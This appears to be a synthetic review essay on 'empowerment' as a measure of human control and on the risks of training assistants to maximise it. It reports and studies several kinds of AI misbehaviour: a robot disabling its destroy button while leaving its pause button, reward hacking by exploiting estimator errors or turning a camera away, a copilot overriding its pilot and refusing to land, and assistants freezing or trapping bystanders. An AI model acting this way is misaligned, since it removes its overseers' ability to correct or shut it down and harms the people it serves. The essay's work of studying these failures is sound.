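$$\max_{p(u)} I\big(U;\,\Gamma(Z_T)\big).$$

Here $U$ is a sequence of changes to the model, $Z_T$ is the model after those changes, and $\Gamma$ lists which goals succeed when the person plans with $Z_T$. Extra detail in the model increases this quantity only if it changes which goals the person can achieve.

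Participants chose medium detail 43 per cent of the time, fine detail 38 per cent and coarse detail 19 per cent. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did, after allowing for people's tendency to repeat their last choice. Dai and colleagues found similar reaction times at all three levels, which suggests that people did not choose medium detail simply because it took less effort. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property people chose to change. People who used medium detail more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24 and does not show that the choice of detail caused their success.

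In simulations of the same task, an agent that used ordinary empowerment to choose the level of detail always chose the finest, regardless of noise, because it counted more possible readings as more states. When it used ordinary empowerment for both decisions, it recovered the true causal links less accurately than an agent that chose at random. So ordinary empowerment can describe how people act on the world without describing what they consider worth noticing. All of this evidence comes from choices, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the mental process behind them.

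### Feeling in control

People's ratings of control can differ from mutual information even in a task with two actions and two outcomes. In experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and rated how much control they had over it. In one condition, the light came on 75 per cent of the time whether they pressed or not, so the mutual information between pressing and the light was zero. Students who were not depressed still reported substantial control. They reported less when the light came on 25 per cent of the time regardless of what they did, although the mutual information was still zero. Depressed students gave more accurate ratings, but Dev and colleagues found no link between depression and illusory control in a preregistered study in 2022.

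Even accurate judgements of control could differ from mutual information, because researchers in this tradition usually measure true control as the difference between the chance of the outcome with the action and without it. If the light comes on 75 per cent of the time after a press and 25 per cent otherwise, the difference is 50 percentage points. It is also 50 points if the light comes on half of the time after a press and never otherwise. If pressing and not pressing are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.19 bits in the first case and 0.31 bits in the second.

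In a 2022 study, Romain Ligneul and colleagues examined how people infer whether they have control. Participants explored a simple environment and predicted what would happen next. In the researchers' account, an internal "actor" model predicts the next state from the current state and the person's action, while a "spectator" model uses the current state alone. If the actor predicts better, the person's actions must affect what happens next.

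This closely resembles the subtraction in Empowerment via Successor Representations. If both models were accurate, the average difference between their log probabilities would be the one-step effective empowerment. People may therefore judge control by something like mutual information but misjudge it because their models are wrong or their expectations distort the comparison. In Ligneul and colleagues' study, people relied more on the spectator after stress they could not escape. The Champalimaud Foundation (2022), where some of the researchers worked, explains that stress, anxiety and depression often lead people to believe their actions do not matter when they do.

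In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, Fielder, Shi and colleagues changed how much control 768 adults felt by making a task easier or harder. They acknowledge that every version was technically controllable. Whether this is a mismatch between felt control and empowerment depends on what the modeller treats as the action. If the action is a keypress at a precise moment, difficulty need not affect the channel's capacity. If the action is what the person intends to do, a harder task makes the channel noisier, because people more often fail to do what they intended.

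*Action and outcome predictability impact sense of agency* (Saad, McCurry and Trafton, 2024) divides the sense of agency into a sense of control over oneself, a sense of control over the environment, and the presence of a goal. Empowerment covers only influence over the environment.

Some evidence connects real influence with positive feelings. Yiu and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which infants smiled and cooed when their movements reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. They also cite Melnikoff and colleagues (2022), who relate empowerment to flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity. But pleasure and absorption differ from feeling in control, and the ratings from users of empowerment-based assistants were inconclusive.

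Some researchers nonetheless assume that empowerment tracks people's sense of agency. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a robot's route through a crowd changes pedestrians' empowerment, and presents this as a measure of its effect on their sense of agency. The evidence comes from numerical simulations, so no people reported how much agency they felt.

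### Should a measure reproduce mistaken feelings?

A supporter of empowerment could reply that a useful measure should correct mistaken feelings of control. The students who thought they controlled the green light were wrong, and an empowerment value of zero was right. An assistant trained to raise people's ratings of their own control could succeed by giving them a button that does nothing and a light that often comes on. An accurate measure of capacity would assign that button a value of zero.

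This is a good reply where people are wrong about what their actions do, but many of the disagreements in these experiments were not mistakes. People can understand the odds and still prefer several possible outcomes to a few certain ones. The participants who chose the size machine to make bigger things were right to do so, although the brightness machine offered just as many bits, and a measure that ignores such differences does not correct their judgement.

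The reply also works better for empowerment than for effective empowerment. Mistry and Liljeholm recall the classic learned helplessness experiments, in which dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. A dog that can escape has some empowerment whether or not it tries to. If it never tries, its effective empowerment is zero, which matches the mistaken belief that nothing it does will help. An estimator that learns from a discouraged person's behaviour could make the same mistake.

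Mistaken feelings about control can also have real effects. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, some participants could end a burst of electric shocks and noise by learning which key to press. Participants' perceived control predicted their emotional reactions to stressors even after accounting for their actual control. An assistant that gives someone more influence without their realising it may therefore do little to relieve their stress, and they may never use it.

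## What goes wrong when an assistant is trained to maximise the estimate?

An assistant trained to maximise an estimate of empowerment can learn to raise the estimate without giving the person more control. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. An estimate may track influence well in recordings of ordinary behaviour but badly after training, because training steers the assistant toward situations where the estimate is high, whatever the reason.

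Training an assistant to maximise estimated empowerment can go wrong in three ways. Choosing the highest estimate favours policies that the estimator overrates, and training can lead the assistant into situations where the estimator was never accurate. Both are problems of estimation error. The third problem is conceptual, since even a perfect estimate can reward influence that the person does not want.

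### Choosing an overrated policy

Suppose a designer compares 1,000 policies for an assistant, all of which give the person the same empowerment. The estimator is unbiased, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The policy with the highest estimate will be the one with the largest positive error, and its estimate will be about 0.65 bits too high on average. The average overestimate is 0.31 bits for ten policies and 0.97 bits for a million, so it grows slowly as the number of policies increases.

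If the policies' true values differ, choosing the highest estimate still helps. Suppose the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The chosen policy's estimate will then be 0.92 bits above the average true value, but its own true value will be only 0.46 bits above that average.

The outcome is worse if the estimator is less accurate for some policies than for others, because the search then tends to select one of the policies with the least accurate estimates. If all 1,000 policies are again equally good, but the errors for ten of them have a standard deviation of 1 bit, one of those ten will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time.

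Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, which has a similar effect to comparing a fixed list of policies. Averaging over many episodes removes most of the random noise in individual rewards, but not the errors that the critic repeats whenever the assistant returns to the same state.

Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect for an assistant. EELMA's typical error of 0.056 bits in the 5 × 5 grid gives a rough idea. If the estimates for 1,000 equally good policies had independent errors of that size, the policy with the highest estimate would be overrated by 0.18 bits, more than the average true value of 0.134 bits. The real effect could be smaller, because those were errors for single states, and some would cancel out over a whole policy.

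The variance proxy failed once in the block-moving gridworld. Du and colleagues explain that its inaccuracy can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal.

### Unfamiliar situations

A critic learns from recorded situations, and its scores elsewhere depend on how the network extrapolates. Suppose an assistant can lead a person into a corridor that appears in none of the recordings. The corridor has two doors, but a faulty partition sends the person to one of two rooms at random whichever door they take, so their true influence is zero. The critic's scores happen to give a reward of 2 bits for every combination of door and room. A choice between two doors can provide at most 1 bit, yet an assistant trained on this reward will learn to lead the person there.

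In Empowerment via Successor Representations, the critic keeps learning from stored episodes while the assistant trains, so visits to the corridor should eventually correct the critic's scores. But if only 100 of 100,000 stored steps come from the corridor, they have little effect on the critic's average loss. The assistant keeps learning from the wrong reward until the critic corrects this error, and may then find another.

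This is a plausible account of how training could fail, but no published experiment appears to demonstrate it for human empowerment.

### Why a lower bound does not prevent this

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the InfoNCE loss, which gives a lower bound on mutual information, only to train the critic. The assistant's reward is the difference between two raw scores. The bound does not apply to this difference, so it does not rule out overestimates.

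In the unfamiliar corridor, the loss would convert two equal scores into probabilities of one half each, correctly showing that the choice of door gives no information about the room. The reward omits this conversion, so raising both scores by 2 bits raises the reward by 2 bits. The backward half of the loss penalises scores that are too high for one situation, but only if that situation is in the training batch.

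The bound also applies only to the data used to calculate it, so a low loss on last week's recordings does not guarantee anything about a corridor the person enters today. Calculating both losses on new recordings would still not give a safe reward, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound.

A variational decoder offers better protection when the probabilities of the actions are known. Suppose the person in the corridor chooses each door half the time, and the decoder wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 to the door that would normally lead to the room they reached. The decoder is right half the time, and the reward is 0.85 bits when it is right and −2.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is −0.74 bits, so this mistake makes the corridor unattractive to the assistant.

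This protection disappears if the estimator has to use assumed frequencies for the person's actions. Suppose the person takes the left door 90 per cent of the time, but the estimator assumes 50 per cent. If the decoder has learned the correct frequencies, the estimate is 0.53 bits, although the true value is still zero. An assistant could then earn reward by leading people into situations where their behaviour is more predictable than the estimator assumes.

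### Influence the person does not want

Better estimation cannot prevent an assistant from pursuing the wrong kind of influence. In the earlier example of the irrelevant switches, an assistant with exact empowerment values would still choose the switches over the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for a family of environments, but they have not shown how often real assistants would face such a choice.

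The mismatch between empowerment and goal attainment matters more when an assistant is trained to maximise the estimate. In ordinary situations, the two may rise and fall together because doors, tools and money tend to increase both. But an assistant that can rearrange the environment is not limited to those situations. It can look for the easiest way to add bits of empowerment, and adding trivial options may be easier than removing a real obstacle.

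Replacing empowerment with a measure of goal attainment removes the incentive to provide useless switches, but creates other problems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximising attainment can game the choice of which goals count. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people can pause or destroy the robot. For most settings, a robot guided by their measure would disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, but it would usually leave the pause button working. They also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They consider it unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would act in these ways only when doing so increased human power as the measure defines it.

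### The copilot that would not land

The clearest observed failure is in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the variance bonus, and 0.001 worked best. Larger weights generally made the copilot put more emphasis on stabilising the craft. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and sometimes prevented landing.

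The reward can favour hovering over landing because a craft in the air can move in many directions, while landing ends the game and any further bonus. Suppose landing earns 200 points more than running out of time, and hovering would keep the variance at 5 for another 500 steps. Hovering then earns a bonus of 2,500 times the weight, so landing gives a higher total reward only if the weight is below 0.08.

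Hovering is probably a case of unwanted influence. A landed craft has few possible futures, so exact empowerment would probably also have favoured staying in the air. The same conflict arises whenever a goal requires someone to give up options, for example by entering a narrow tunnel. Du and colleagues describe the failure as a limitation of assistance through pure empowerment.

Overriding the pilot is a different problem, caused by an error in the proxy. If the copilot ignores every command, the pilot's true empowerment is zero, but the bonus could stay high because it did not depend on whether the copilot obeyed. Du and colleagues did not report true empowerment for the lander, so nobody knows how much each problem contributed. They calculated the bonus from simulated trajectories rather than with a learned critic, so the result is not evidence about critics in unfamiliar situations.

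### An assistant that limits its own observations

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the assistant share a state. In discussing its limitations, the paper warns that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. It doesn't explain how this would happen or test it.

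In the earlier example of a timetable on the wall, the person's effective empowerment is zero if the assistant's camera can see the timetable, and 1 bit if it cannot. An assistant trained to maximise this estimate could therefore gain reward by turning its camera away, without changing anything for the person.

An estimator could calculate both values correctly, because each describes the assistant's current observations. The fault would then lie in the definition, which bases the person's influence on what the assistant can see. Hiding part of the present can raise the true mutual information in this way, although hiding part of the future cannot. A designer could reduce the risk by calculating the reward from sensors the assistant does not control.

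### Helping one person at another's expense

A measure of one person's empowerment also leaves out everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5 × 5 grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each planned a path to a goal, and earned a point and got a new goal when they reached it. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes.

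Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander's empowerment. After training, they compared the bystander's empowerment under each assistant with its level under an assistant that acted at random, and called it "disempowerment" when the level was lower under the trained assistant. The table shows how often this happened with each type of assistant in 100 generated environments.

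| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates therefore ranged from 27 to 96 per cent overall, but only from 27 to 56 per cent for empowerment-maximising assistants. The two objectives differed significantly only when the assistant could move any box, with or without freezing. So assistants that infer the user's goal can cause the same problem, and in these environments they were sometimes much worse for the bystander.

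The rates are also a poor guide to the size of the harm. If the experiments counted any fall in the bystander's empowerment, as the definition does, an assistant with small, random effects on the bystander would count as disempowering them in about half of the environments. None of the four rates for empowerment-maximising assistants is clearly above half, and two are clearly below it. The rates also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. If the random assistant sometimes froze the bystander, a trained assistant that never did so would look good by comparison.

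The researchers then examined layouts where the bystander was especially disempowered. In one, the empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant used boxes to create a narrow passage and waited inside it, though not consistently across training runs. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there, because freeing them did not help the user.

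Where freezing was possible, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, and Yang and colleagues think this removes the reason to freeze them. If so, the lower rate depends on a simplification in the estimator, and a calculation based on the bystander's real behaviour might not protect them in the same way.

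Disempower-Grid mainly illustrates unwanted influence, because even an exact value for the user's empowerment would omit the harm to the bystander. It does not test a learned critic. The program simulates three steps, varies one person's first action, and records where that person ends up. Everyone else acts at random throughout, and so does the person after the first action. The paper's formal definition instead uses everyone's actual policies, so the simulated measure can miss some of the ways a trained assistant would respond to the bystander.

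Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it often takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense and the resulting losses exceed any gains elsewhere. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the losses are larger. But the theorem does explain why the same layout can be harmful with one assistant and harmless with another, since the result depends on which actions the assistant chooses.

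One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues gave the two equal weight in 110 layouts where players had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take.

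A simple sum also allows large gains for one person to outweigh another's loss of all choice. If the user gains 5 bits and the bystander loses their only bit, the sum rises by 4. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a different way:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ determines how strongly the formula protects people with little power. If two people start with 1 bit each and $\xi$ is 1, then $P$ is zero. If one person falls to zero bits, $P$ becomes negative however much the other gains. The formula uses their measure of goal attainment, and they have not tested it with a trained assistant.

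### Checking a trained assistant

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a learned estimate of human empowerment stays accurate while an assistant learns to raise it. The closest evidence is about an agent's own empowerment. It comes from the pendulum controller, which failed even though its estimator's map was roughly correct. Zhao and colleagues did not establish whether optimisation had made that estimator less accurate.

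Researchers could test this directly in a small gridworld by training an assistant on the learned estimate, saving copies of its policy throughout training, and calculating the exact effective empowerment under each copy. They would need to use the states that each copy visits, since accuracy on the original recordings is weak evidence of accuracy in new situations. They could also calculate the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and measure how often the simulated person reaches their goals.

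The results would help distinguish between the possible failures. If the estimate kept rising while the exact value stopped rising or fell, the assistant would be exploiting estimation error. If both rose while the human reached their goals less often, the problem would be a mismatch between empowerment and human control. In a very small world, however, the critic may see every state during training, so researchers would have to leave some states out of its early training data to see what happens in unfamiliar ones.

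In large environments, designers can partly check the estimate with a second estimator that the assistant was not trained on. They should fit it to new recordings made with the trained assistant. If the two estimators' errors are independent, the second does not tend to overrate the policy that scored highest on the first. But similar networks trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. In the example with 1,000 policies, if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second estimator would still overrate that policy by 0.52 bits on average. The two estimates would differ by only 0.13 bits, so designers could mistake their agreement for evidence that both are accurate.

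Some errors can be detected without a second estimator. For a single choice among five actions, average mutual information cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so a higher average estimate must be wrong. This check works only if the estimate has no unknown constant, so it cannot be used on the raw reward in Empowerment via Successor Representations. Neither this check nor a second estimator can detect influence that is real but unwanted.

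### Limiting how hard the assistant optimises

Designers can also penalise an assistant for departing from known behaviour. A common form of this penalty replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_0$ is the known behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, with everything measured in bits, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by $2^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results. If the known behaviour leads people into the unfamiliar corridor 0.1 per cent of the time, a false reward of 2 bits raises this to only 0.4 per cent when $\lambda$ is 1.

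The penalty limits useful actions just as strongly. If the known behaviour opens a valuable locked door 0.1 per cent of the time, a true reward of 2 bits also raises this to only 0.4 per cent. Small departures from the known behaviour can also add up over time. An assistant that departs from it in 1 per cent of its steps will do so at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes, and may then reach states on which the critic was not trained.

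*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps its assistant close to known behaviour in another way, by using the estimate only to decide how much of an existing text the assistant learns to write. The assistant never searches for new text with a better score, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the estimate. The method still selects for some errors, because it favours passages whose predictability the language model overestimates.

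Heitzig and Potham suggest soft maximisation, in which the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term human power expected after the action and $\beta$ determines how strongly the robot favours actions with higher $Q$. They argue that $\beta$ should balance two risks. Lowering it leads to more actions that the measure correctly identifies as disempowering, while raising it leads to more actions that only seem empowering because the robot's model is wrong or the measure misses some aspect of power.

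If the robot used this rule to choose among the 1,000 equally good policies, it would overrate its choice by about 0.03 bits on average when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.14 bits when $\beta$ is 5, compared with 0.65 bits if it always picked the highest estimate. But if one policy were truly 1 bit better than the rest, the robot would choose it only about 0.2 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 3 per cent when $\beta$ is 5.

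Of these limits, only a small weight on the estimate has direct evidence from an assistant, since it stopped the lander copilot from hovering. However, Du and colleagues chose the weight by counting successful landings, which required knowing the task. The right weight also depends on units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by 10,000, so the weight would have to be 10,000 times smaller. And a small weight helps only when another reward encourages what the person wants. In Empowerment via Successor Representations, the estimate is the whole reward, so scaling it down would not change which policy gets the most reward.

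### Monitoring instead of rewarding

Designers can avoid most of this pressure by training the assistant on something else and using empowerment only to monitor it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this for their bound from usage logs. Yang and colleagues monitored the bystander's empowerment, which let them detect losses that the assistant's own reward did not measure. But the assistant then no longer learns to increase the person's influence, so its helpfulness has to come from another objective.

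Developers who use the estimate only for monitoring can also end up optimising it. If they build ten equally good versions of an assistant and release the one with the highest estimate, errors of 0.2 bits will make the winner look 0.31 bits better than it is, on average. If they keep revising the assistant until the monitor shows no problem, they may remove only the problems that the monitor can detect.
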